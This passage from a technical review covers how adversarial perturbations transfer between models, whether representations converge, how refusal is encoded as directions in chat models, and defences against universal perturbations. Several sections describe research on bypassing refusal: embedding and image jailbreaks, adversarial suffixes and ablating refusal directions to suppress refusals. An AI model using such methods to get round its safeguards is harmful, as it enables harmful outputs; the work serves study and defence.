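The rates are also uncertain. Each one in the table comes from five simulated drives of 8–12 frames each, so differences of a few points mean little. The researchers recorded how often the models gave unsafe advice without a patch but didn't publish that rate, so some of the apparent transfer may be errors the models would have made anyway.

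### A shared memory inside SAM3

Different kinds of input can also meet in a shared part of a single model. Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, studied SAM3, a Meta model that tracks an object through a video. The user picks out the object in the first frame with a mask covering it, a click on it, a box around it or a typed phrase. A decoder turns this prompt into an outline. SAM3 then combines the outline with the picture to form memory features, which it uses to find the object in later frames.

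Shen and colleagues gave SAM3 the same object as a mask, a point and a box, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting features. The table gives the range of averages over four video collections.

| Features | Mask and point | Mask and box | Point and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.761–0.784 | 0.611–0.682 | 0.848–0.860 |
| Memory | 0.983–0.993 | 0.993–0.999 | 0.985–0.994 |

If the memory features hardly depend on the type of prompt, a perturbation that disrupts them should work for every type. The researchers computed one perturbation of at most 10 gray levels with a single prompt type, added it to every frame and tested it with the other types. They compared it with an earlier attack aimed at the outline. The scores below measure how well SAM3 tracked the object on the DAVIS17 collection, from 0 to 100.

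| Perturbation | Mask | Point | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 72.1 | 89.1 |
| Aimed at memory, made with masks | 8.4 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Aimed at memory, made with points | 17.7 | 5.7 | 11.2 |
| Aimed at memory, made with boxes | 15.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Aimed at the outline, made with points | 55.4 | 23.9 | 47.4 |
| Aimed at the outline, made with boxes | 62.1 | 21.8 | 52.5 |

The perturbation made with masks also worked when the user typed a phrase. On three video collections tested this way, it reduced a different tracking score from 60–71 to 8.5–18.4.

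The attack on memory clearly carries over to other prompts. It is less clear that the older attack failed, as Shen and colleagues argue, because it was tied to one prompt type. The version made with boxes was weaker than the version made with points when tested on boxes, and slightly stronger when tested on points. Both versions did worst on masks, perhaps because a mask gives SAM3 more information about the object than a click does.

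The similarity figures also need a baseline. All three memories contain the same video frame and usually a similar outline, so we would expect them to be alike. The researchers don't report how similar the memories of two different objects are. If that figure were 0.95, say, 0.98 would be weak evidence of a shared representation. The attack is better evidence, because disrupting these features stops the tracking whichever prompt the user gives.

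Shen and colleagues also attacked other video models, and the score of one version of SAM2 fell from 89.0 to 12.1. They computed a new perturbation for each model, so the experiment doesn't test transfer between models.

### Equal outputs from different coordinates

Every prompt in SAM3 leads to the same memory, where each number has the same role whatever the prompt. Two separately trained models don't share coordinates in this way, even if they give identical answers.

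Suppose the last hidden layer of model A has two numbers, $(a, b)$, and its output is $a$. Model B stores the same numbers in the opposite order, $(b, a)$, and outputs the second one, so the two models give the same output for every input. A change to the input that lowers $a$ by 2 lowers both outputs by 2. But if we add $(-2, 0)$ directly to each model's hidden layer, A's output falls by 2 and B's doesn't change.

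Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, generalize this example. Their first network turns an input $x$ into activations $\phi(x)$ and computes $w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the outputs are equal and a perturbation of the input has the same effect on both networks, as with rotated copies of a toy network. However, adding $\delta$ to the activations changes the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the best perturbation for the first network, the second change is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ as large as the first (less than 2% for 4,096 dimensions), and half the time it has the opposite sign.

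The second network still has an equivalent direction, $Q^{-1}\delta$, which changes its output by exactly $w \cdot \delta$. So two models may share a feature but store it differently, even if a direction copied from one has no effect in the other. This is another reason, besides shared training data, why an input perturbation that transfers between models doesn't show that their internal directions match.

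Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten image classifiers with the same design and training data but different random initial weights. Universal pixel perturbations, made to turn one class into another, worked about as well or slightly less well on networks they weren't made for. Perturbations added to a hidden layer worked on the original network but usually failed on the others. The occasional exceptions were at the first layer, where the networks may not have diverged much. The size limit for the pixel perturbations was at least 0.25, a quarter of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so some may have contained visible parts of the target class. That would make their transfer less surprising.

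The researchers then tried to make language models comply with harmful requests by perturbing their input embeddings. These perturbations seldom transferred between independently developed models, but they often transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in their fine-tuning.

Two measures of similarity help explain the difference. Cosine similarity, which compares activations coordinate by coordinate, was above 0.9 between the versions of Llama and below 0.05 between independent models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs each model represents as similar, so rotating one model's activations doesn't affect it. CKA was above 0.99 between the versions of Llama, but it also reached 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. Those pairs apparently arrange texts in nearly the same way but in different coordinates, much like A and B.

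### Why some image attacks failed to transfer

This work began with a puzzling result in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024), which tested more than 40 models. Images that made one model comply with harmful requests rarely worked on another, even though fixed pieces of text with the same purpose had worked across language models.

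Gupta and colleagues argue that an image is an input to the encoder but acts on the language model more like a change to its activations. They compared how vision-language models represented the same pictures. Just after the projector, no two models had similar representations. By the last layer, the representations were similar again in models built on the same language model. When they perturbed the projector's output directly instead of the picture, the perturbations did transfer, which suggests that the projector is the obstacle to transfer.

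Yet Huang and colleagues' perturbations transferred between vision-language models with different projectors. The two results may differ because the perturbations had different goals. A perturbation can spoil a caption by making the encoder represent the picture as something else, such as cheese. Every projector has learned to map its encoder's output into its language model's input space, so each language model receives a representation of cheese. An image meant to override a chat model's training may instead need particular values at the language model's input, and those depend on the projector. Neither group tested this explanation. A test could make both kinds of perturbation on the same models and compare how well they transfer.

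### Whether models converge

If separately trained models represent the world more similarly as they improve, we might expect attacks to transfer better between them. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable models, including models of images and models of text, approach a common statistical model of reality. Some of their evidence is that, in better models, two pictures that a vision model represents as similar are more likely to have captions that a language model represents as similar.

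*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two flaws in the similarity measurements. With a fixed number of examples, models with wider layers get higher CKA scores even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs to choose from. Better models tend to be both wider and deeper, so their scores would rise even if their representations were not converging.

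To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recomputed the score many times. They set a threshold $\tau$ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed and rescaled the real score $s$ to

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Suppose a pair of large models scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, and a pair of small models scores 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.2, so the larger models' apparent advantage disappears.

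Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Before the correction, CKA scores correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size. A second measure counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours two models share, and its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods.

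Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best match over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so whether the whole arrangement converges remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in both scale and what they compare, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret.

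Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between untrained ones with random weights. Shuffling wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because two untrained networks of similar design may well preserve the same similarities among their inputs. Their match would then be real even though neither has learned anything. Shared training data could explain some of the rest, since in toy networks changing the correlations in the data was enough to raise transfer from 5% to 98%.

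Researchers still disagree about how much these objections matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that alignment scores may partly reflect spurious correlations, and asks for tests of how a model uses its representations. Perturbations can provide such tests because they change the model's behavior.

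Even the original hypothesis wouldn't imply that a direction copied from one model works in another, because CKA is unaffected by rotation. Shared neighbourhoods give even less reason to expect this, since the same push can change a nearest neighbour in one model but not in the other. Suppose model A places a cat at 0, a dog at 1 and a truck at 10 on a line, while model B places them at 0, 1 and 3. In both models, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and the truck's nearest neighbour is the dog. Moving the dog 1.5 toward the truck, to 2.5, puts it closest to the truck in B, but in A it is still closest to the cat.

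## How many directions govern refusal in chat models

To find out which internal directions a perturbation affects, and how many, researchers have to change a model's activations directly and see how its behaviour changes. Showing that the perturbation works on several models isn't enough. Researchers have often run such experiments on refusal, in which a chat model declines a request. Refusal is usually easy to recognize, and a well-known claim is that a single direction controls it. Most of the experiments use small models with public weights, so the results may not apply to the largest current models.

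### One direction from two averages

The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests:

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h(z_j).$$

$h$ stands for the activations at a chosen point in the model, $x_i$ for the harmful requests and $z_j$ for the harmless ones. If the activations average (3, 1) on the harmful requests and (1, 1) on the harmless ones, the refusal direction is the difference, (2, 0).

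In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a chat model's activations mediates refusal. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse fewer harmful ones.

But subtracting one average from another always gives one direction, no matter how many the model uses. If half of the harmful requests moved the activations along one direction and the other half along a second, $r$ would point between the two. The success of $r$ shows that it overlaps with whatever controls refusal, but doesn't rule out other directions that also control it.

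### Cones in which every direction works

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They looked for directions that make refusal steadily more likely as one adds more of them, and whose removal affects harmful requests but not harmless ones. They then searched for whole regions of such directions, of the form

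$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where the $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and at least one weight is above zero. A region of this shape is a cone. The weights can't be negative, because subtracting one refusal direction would work against the others.

The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested 256 vectors drawn at random from each cone. As the number of dimensions grew, more of these vectors had little effect, and this happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models than in the larger ones.

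Refusal can depend on a single quantity even when the cone has five dimensions. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first exceeds a threshold. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles, but adding either one raises the first number by 0.71. Every positive mixture of them also raises it, so they span a two-dimensional cone even though the decision depends on one number. In the same way, five directions at right angles to each other can each have a cosine of 0.45 with a single decisive direction. Similarly, two perturbations of the linear classifier had no pixel in common, but both worked by raising the same score.

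The effects of removing directions are harder to explain this way. If a harmful request produces a signal along the decisive direction, removing one of those five directions weakens the signal by only a fifth, which would prevent a refusal only if the signal was already close to the threshold.

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether refusal directions at right angles are independent. Removing one of them leaves the other unchanged at that point in the model, but later layers can mix them. The researchers found a direction at right angles to $r$, and removing either one changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ satisfy it if, at every layer $l$,

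$$\cos(x^{(l)}, \lambda) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\mu}, \lambda) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(x^{(l)}, \mu) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda}, \mu).$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the model's normal activation at layer $l$, and $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ is its activation in a run with $\mu$ removed.

Researchers searched for directions that influence refusal but barely affect one another. They found several, though each new one had less influence. When they combined the directions, the effects added up, and they conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms.

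The condition doesn't quite establish that, because it only concerns whether the directions affect each other. In the two-number example, removing one direction leaves the amount of the other unchanged, yet both act through the same number. Their effects would also add up if each direction carried part of one signal.

### Directions for 11 kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three chat models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six of the categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits (requests for things it can't do and requests that treat it as a person). Another two cover requests that are too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last is over-refusal,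 in which a model declines a harmless request that sounds dangerous.

The researchers computed each direction from 32 requests in its category and 32 ordinary harmless ones. The table gives the cosines between six of the directions in Gemma.

| | Hate speech | Crime | Over-refusal | Treated as a person | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Hate speech | | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
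| Crime | | | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Over-refusal | | | | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| Treated as a person | | | | | 0.46 |

Cosines between the 11 directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6. New samples from the same category gave directions with an average cosine above 0.95, so the small samples don't explain the differences between categories. The directions form two groups, one for safety and over-refusal and one for the model's limits and unclear requests. Cosines average 0.71 within the first group, 0.64 within the second, and 0.42 between the two.

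Typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are weak evidence of a common refusal direction, even though two random vectors in a space of this size would have a cosine of about 0.02. Ten of the directions come from subtracting the same harmless average, which makes them more alike. If this average and the averages for two categories are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle. The lines from the harmless corner to the other two meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5, even if the two categories share nothing except their distance from the harmless requests. Over-refusal, the only category with its own harmless requests, is also the one with a cosine below zero.

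Singular values lead to a similar conclusion. The 55 pairwise cosines average 0.55, which implies that one direction accounts for at least 59% of the total squared length of the 11 directions. Two directions account for at least 74%. If every pair of the 11 directions were 60 degrees apart, one direction would account for 55%. We therefore can't determine from the geometry alone whether the different kinds of refusal have a common cause.

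### Steering along different directions

Joad and colleagues then steered the models toward refusal along each direction. Their test set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and the unmodified model refused half of each. The table gives results for Gemma at four steering strengths. Each pair gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless requests that it refused.

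| Direction added | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Treated as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 99 / 96 |
| Incomplete | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act like one control, which raises refusal and over-refusal together. The directions give nearly identical results at strength 100, but this is weak evidence because the model refuses almost everything at that strength. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the results converge at high strength. At strength 60, over-refusal still ranges from 47% to 100% across directions.

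However, the trade-off is similar even when the strengths differ. At strength 30, the crime direction makes the model refuse 98% of harmful requests, with 66% over-refusal. At strength 60, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produces the same over-refusal, and the model refuses 100% of harmful requests. We would expect this from the two-number example, where a direction that overlaps less with the decisive one needs more strength to have the same effect.

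The test can show little difference, since the model refused at least 89% of harmful requests at every strength in the table. Over-refusal at strength 10 is also puzzling. It is only 20–29%, although it should be 50% without steering, and adding a refusal direction shouldn't lower it.

Removing a direction revealed clearer differences than adding one. When a direction computed from safety refusals was removed, Gemma refused far fewer requests in the safety categories. But it still refused 34–45% of the requests in each of the four categories that concern its limits or unclear requests, so those refusals must depend partly on something else. The 11 directions are much more alike in their ability to cause refusals when added than in which refusals depend on them.

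### A shared core and different reasons

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations of Gemma and Llama into features. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones it answered. They found some features common to all 11 categories and a larger number specific to one or a few.

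The size of the core is uncertain. In each of three layers of Gemma, the researchers compared the top 1,000 features for every category and reported that 878 to 893 of them appear in all 11 lists. This contradicts their pairwise counts, since some pairs of lists share only 731 to 787 features. Even those counts are far higher than the 61 or so that two random lists drawn from 16,384 features would share. But such long lists may exaggerate the overlap. A feature that is never active has a difference of zero in every category, so if inactive features fill the lower part of each list, the lists could overlap there merely because those features are inactive.

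Steering with features is better evidence. Adding the top ten features for a category generally increased both refusal and over-refusal, as adding the full directions did. Adding ten random features had much weaker effects.

The category-specific part seems to affect the reasons a model gives for refusing. When the researchers steered Gemma along the direction for requests that treat it as a person, all 25 of its responses to harmful requests cited its own limits. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. When they used the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the responses treated the request as unclear, and when they used the one for inappropriate topics, all of them cited safety or ethics. The effect was weaker in Llama, where steering along the first direction most often produced a safety reason.

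These differences might come from the topics of the requests rather than the kind of refusal. Joad and colleagues found that every category covered many topics. They also rewrote requests to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, and computed new directions from the rewritten requests. Rewriting safety requests as requests beyond the model's abilities increased the number of responses that cited the model's limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewrites of safety requests had no such effect, and three rewrites in the opposite direction changed only 4 to 7 responses, which could easily be chance. The topic therefore doesn't fully determine the reason for refusal, but the evidence for this comes mostly from one comparison.

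In the two-number example, the first number could determine whether the model refuses and the second what reason it gives. Adding either direction would then cause a refusal, but the explanations would differ.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how such directions take effect. They made refusal vectors in three different ways for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they looked for the smallest set of connections in the model that reproduced at least 85% of its effect. Each set contained roughly a tenth of the model's connections. The sets overlapped by about 90%, and a set found for one vector also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large reproduced less than 10% of the effect. This is direct evidence that different directions can act through largely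 the same connections in later layers.

The vectors worked mainly by changing the information that attention passes between words. When the researchers fixed the attention weights between words, steering lost only about 9% of its effect.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar combination of shared and separate parts in refusals for safety reasons and refusals for lack of knowledge. The study used 213 sets of matched requests. A set might ask for the phone numbers of an invented person and a real private person, and include a similar but answerable request for each. Across six models, the cosine similarity between the two refusal directions peaked at 0.70–0.79. Each kind of refusal was compared with its own answerable requests, so this similarity is less likely to come from a shared harmless average than it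 was for the 11 categories.

Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, with a length of 0.92–0.95, and a separate part, with a length of 0.32–0.39. These lengths follow from the cosines, so they add no further evidence. Even two directions at right angles would have a common part of length 0.71 by this method.

Training a classifier on one kind of refusal and testing it on the other is more informative. A classifier trained on activations from safety refusals recognized knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The parts specific to each kind became distinct mainly in the last layers. Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

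### Recognizing harm and refusing

The usual refusal direction is also ambiguous because it comes from comparing harmful requests, which models mostly refuse, with harmless ones, which they mostly answer. It may therefore reflect whether a request is harmful as well as whether the model refuses it.

Joad and colleagues separated the two in Gemma by comparing harmless requests that it wrongly refused with harmless ones that it answered. The direction between these groups had an average cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the usual refusal direction. Directions from separate samples of the same groups had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with one another, so noise alone doesn't explain the low figure. When they instead compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmful ones that it answered, the similarity with the usual direction was 0.47. The separation was less clear with a different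 collection of requests, which raised the similarity for harmless requests from 0.10 to 0.39.

The usual direction thus seems to contain a good deal of information about harm. Adding it may cause a refusal by making the model process a harmless request as harmful. This agrees with a 2025 study by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues. According to *Minionese* (2026), they found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model could still represent a request as harmful when it failed to refuse.

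*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that capturing 80% of the variation in activations takes substantially more directions for wrongful refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. A single direction may therefore describe wrongful refusals less well.

### What affects the count

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, suggests that refusal is so concentrated partly because refusals in the training data start in the same way, for example with "I'm sorry". Labunets measured concentration in one small model with the ratio from Kamath and colleagues' theorem, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. For sets of 60 harmful requests, the ratio was between about 1 and 3. The triangle argument applies here too, since 60 requests at equal distances from one another and from the harmless average would give a ratio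 of about 2. However, the ratio rose when the openings were more varied, which that argument wouldn't explain. Refusal also became harder to disrupt by interfering with a single direction.

The number of refusal directions found can also depend on the language and the layer measured. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that the refusal direction for Belarusian closely matches the one for English, while the one for Bashkir is almost at right angles to it. The comparison used a single layer, and the signal for Bashkir was strongest in later layers, so the comparison may have missed some of what the languages share.

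Refusal directions also help explain when adversarial text transfers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) found that transfer among 13 open models was inconsistent. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) later found that transfer correlates with how far the text moves a model's activations along its refusal direction. The correlation doesn't imply that different models store refusal in the same coordinates, because researchers compute each model's refusal direction from that model's own activations.

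## Attempts to repair or steer models through shared directions

If a few shared directions cause a model's errors or govern a behaviour, researchers should be able to repair the model by making it insensitive to those directions, or steer the behaviour by moving the activations along them. They have mostly tested repair on image classifiers and steering on language models. Steering can make chat models refuse requests, but it is less dependable for many other behaviours.

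### Fine-tuning on known perturbations

After discovering universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to train the network VGG-F to resist them. They computed ten perturbations for it, then trained it for five more passes through its training images. Each image had a 50% chance of carrying one of the ten, scaled to the smallest size that fooled the network on that image.

A new universal perturbation computed for the fine-tuned network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. A second round with ten fresh perturbations gave a rate of 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%. The network also made slightly more mistakes on clean images.

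Ten perturbations span at most ten dimensions. If they had covered all the directions in which VGG-F was weak, one round of training should have helped much more. The weakness may therefore involve many more directions, as the singular values of the boundary normals suggested. But the training method could also be the cause. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suspect that the network overfits to the perturbations, which stay fixed while its weights change.

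### Perturbations shared by groups of images

Their solution is to compute new perturbations throughout training. Finding a true universal perturbation at every step would take too long, so they use perturbations that only have to work on a small group of images:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images and split it into groups of, say, 64.
2. Start with a small random perturbation for each group and add it to every image in the group.
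3. Average the gradients of the loss over the group, and change each pixel of the perturbation by a fixed step in the direction that raises the average loss. Cut off any values above the size limit.
4. Repeat step 3 a few times.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its loss on the perturbed images and, in most settings, on the clean ones as well.
6. Go on to the next batch and compute new perturbations.

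Training on perturbations shared by groups of images is the same as ordinary adversarial training when each group contains one image. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image can do at least as much damage as one who must use the same perturbation for a group, who can do at least as much as one who must use a single perturbation for every image. Training on shared perturbations therefore prepares the network for a stronger attack than a universal one, but a weaker one than ordinary adversarial training assumes.

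The method also caps the loss for each image, so pushing the probability of the correct label below 20% does not increase the loss further. Without the cap, a perturbation can achieve a high average loss by making the network extremely confident in a few wrong answers while leaving most answers correct.

Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by the smallest universal perturbation they could find that made a network misclassify at least 75% of images. The table gives this perturbation's max norm in gray levels for CIFAR-10 and for 200 categories of ImageNet.

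| Data | Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Smallest perturbation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, one image at a time | 89.7 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, mild | 93.4 | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, stronger | 89.9 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 77.6 | 8.4 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, one image at a time | 71.8 | 23.9 |
| ImageNet | Shared, mild | 77.4 | 14.9 |
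| ImageNet | Shared, stronger | 72.7 | 25.6 |

Mild shared adversarial training made both networks more robust with almost no loss of accuracy, while tripling their robustness lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Most of the gain in robustness comes from adversarial training in general, since ordinary adversarial training did nearly as well on ImageNet. The measurements are also noisy. In one case, training against larger perturbations lowered the measured robustness from 17.4 to 12.7 gray levels, so the search probably misses some small perturbations that would fool the network.

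None of these networks became immune, but on ImageNet the perturbations that still fooled them were clearly visible. On CIFAR-10, after the strongest training, the perturbations looked somewhat like objects. They could hide a cat so completely that a person couldn't recognize it either, in which case the network's error is hardly a mistake.

Adversarial training also changed which wrong labels the images received. The ordinary ImageNet network gave nearly all perturbed images the same wrong label, an extreme case of the dominant labels found in 2016. Networks with either kind of adversarial training spread their wrong answers over many labels, plausibly because they no longer have a direction that raises one label's score on almost every image. Jetley and colleagues had linked such directions to those a network uses to classify images, and Mummadi and colleagues recommend repeating that analysis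 on defended networks.

Training that makes a model more resistant to universal perturbations can leave it less resistant to input-specific ones than other training would. Mummadi and colleagues also trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene, and attacked them with perturbations meant to make them output the labels of a different scene. Ordinary adversarial training raised the size of the smallest successful universal perturbation from 20 to 63 gray levels, and shared training raised it to 112. The smallest successful input-specific perturbation was 11 gray levels after ordinary adversarial training and 5.9 after shared training. The researchers' explanation is that an input-specific perturbation can erase the edges of objects in its image, while a universal one can only add patterns because the attacker doesn't know where the edges will be.

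### A game with no stable outcome

Repeated fine-tuning resembles a game in which the attacker picks a perturbation, the defender adjusts the classifier, and the attacker picks again. In *Universal Adversarial Directions*, Choi and Farnia (2022) asked whether this game has a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of fixed choices that neither side can improve on alone.

Suppose all A inputs have the value 1, all B inputs have the value −1, and the classifier answers "A" above a threshold of 0. The attacker can add any number between −1.5 and 1.5, as long as it is the same for every input. Adding 1.5 moves the B inputs to 0.5, so the classifier calls them A. The defender raises the threshold to 1.5, which makes every answer correct again. But then the attacker does better by adding nothing, because the unperturbed A inputs are below the new threshold. The defender moves the threshold back to 0, and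 the cycle repeats.

Choi and Farnia prove that no single non-zero universal perturbation can be part of a pure equilibrium if the defender can choose a classifier that first adds a constant to its input, because such a classifier can subtract any known perturbation exactly. This explains why a defence against known perturbations can leave a network open to new ones. The theorem doesn't predict how fine-tuning will go, because it assumes a defender who knows the perturbation in advance and can pick the best possible classifier.

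The outcome changes if the attacker must keep to one direction but can choose the perturbation's size and sign for each input. In the example, the attacker can now subtract 1.5 from the A inputs and add 1.5 to the B inputs. No threshold classifies both correctly, so the defender has to find another property that distinguishes A from B.

Choi and Farnia prove that an approximate version of this game can have an equilibrium with one fixed direction. The defender minimizes

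$$L(f) + \eta\,\sigma_1(f)^2,$$

where $L(f)$ is the classifier's average loss on clean inputs, $\sigma_1(f)$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of loss gradients, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the attack. The attacker uses the singular direction that belongs to $\sigma_1$. The proof requires that no other singular value equals $\sigma_1$ at the defender's best choice, along with a convexity condition that real networks may not meet. If several singular values tie for largest, the attacker chooses at random within the subspace they span. A defender who keeps reducing the largest singular value may well produce such a tie, so suppressing one direction can simply make the next one equally important.

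The paper also compares how well the two kinds of attack transfer between six ImageNet networks. Universal perturbations computed by following gradients were almost exactly at right angles between networks, with absolute cosines of at most 0.01. They still transferred to some extent, with fooling rates of 11–64% on other networks. The universal directions had absolute cosines of 0.13 to 0.35, far above the roughly 0.003 expected by chance, and their fooling rates on other networks were 45–80%. The networks therefore share something that the universal directions capture better.

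### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Later defences train on a wider range of perturbations or avoid computing universal ones. Sun and colleagues found that universal perturbations lower the entropy of late layers, which means that a few neurons dominate. So they alter clean images to lower this entropy, then fine-tune the network to label the altered images correctly. The method needs at most 5% of the training images and no universal perturbations.

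In seven networks, this reduced the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8% and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 points. Fine-tuning six of the networks on ten known perturbations left a success rate of 22.3%. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, reduced the rate to 2.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 76.2% for VGG-F, which counts any change of label caused by a newly computed perturbation. Sun and colleagues appear to have computed their perturbations for the original networks and reused them on the repaired ones. Computing new perturbations for the repaired networks would be a harder test, and the game analysis suggests the difference could be large.

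Certified training addresses this problem by proving a minimum accuracy that holds for every perturbation up to a given size, including ones nobody has computed yet. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (Xu and Singh, 2024) introduced a version for universal perturbations. As with shared training, preparing for the weaker attack preserved more accuracy on clean inputs, up to 10.3% more than certified training against input-specific perturbations.

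Training directly on universal perturbations disturbs each category more than necessary, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), because each perturbation is made to work on all categories at once. The survey describes a method that makes separate perturbations for each category instead, and reports better accuracy under attack and less computation for training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

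Many defences for vision-language models fine-tune the image encoder. According to *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a method called FARE trains CLIP's encoder to give a perturbed picture nearly the same output that the original encoder gave the clean one. Because models share encoders, a repaired encoder whose outputs have barely changed could in principle replace the original in every model built on it. However, *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that different ways of fine-tuning produce models that are robust in some tests and weaker in others. It proposes training these models together so that they learn from one another.

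### Steering that works on average

Steering tests the other prediction, that a shared direction can control a behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on 36 behaviours of the chat model Llama 2 7B. Each behaviour had a set of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the behaviour. For question $i$, let $d_i$ be the model's activations with the answer that shows the behaviour minus its activations with the other answer. The steering vector is the average of these differences,

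$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

The researchers computed $s$ from 250 questions and added it to the activations while the model answered 500 others. On average across all the behaviours, this moved the model's preference toward the answer that showed the relevant behaviour, but on about a third of the questions it moved the preference away from it. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

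A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how a positive average can coexist with so many failures. Suppose steering affects question $i$ in proportion to $d_i \cdot s$, the inner product of its own difference with the steering vector. The average effect over the questions used to compute $s$ is then

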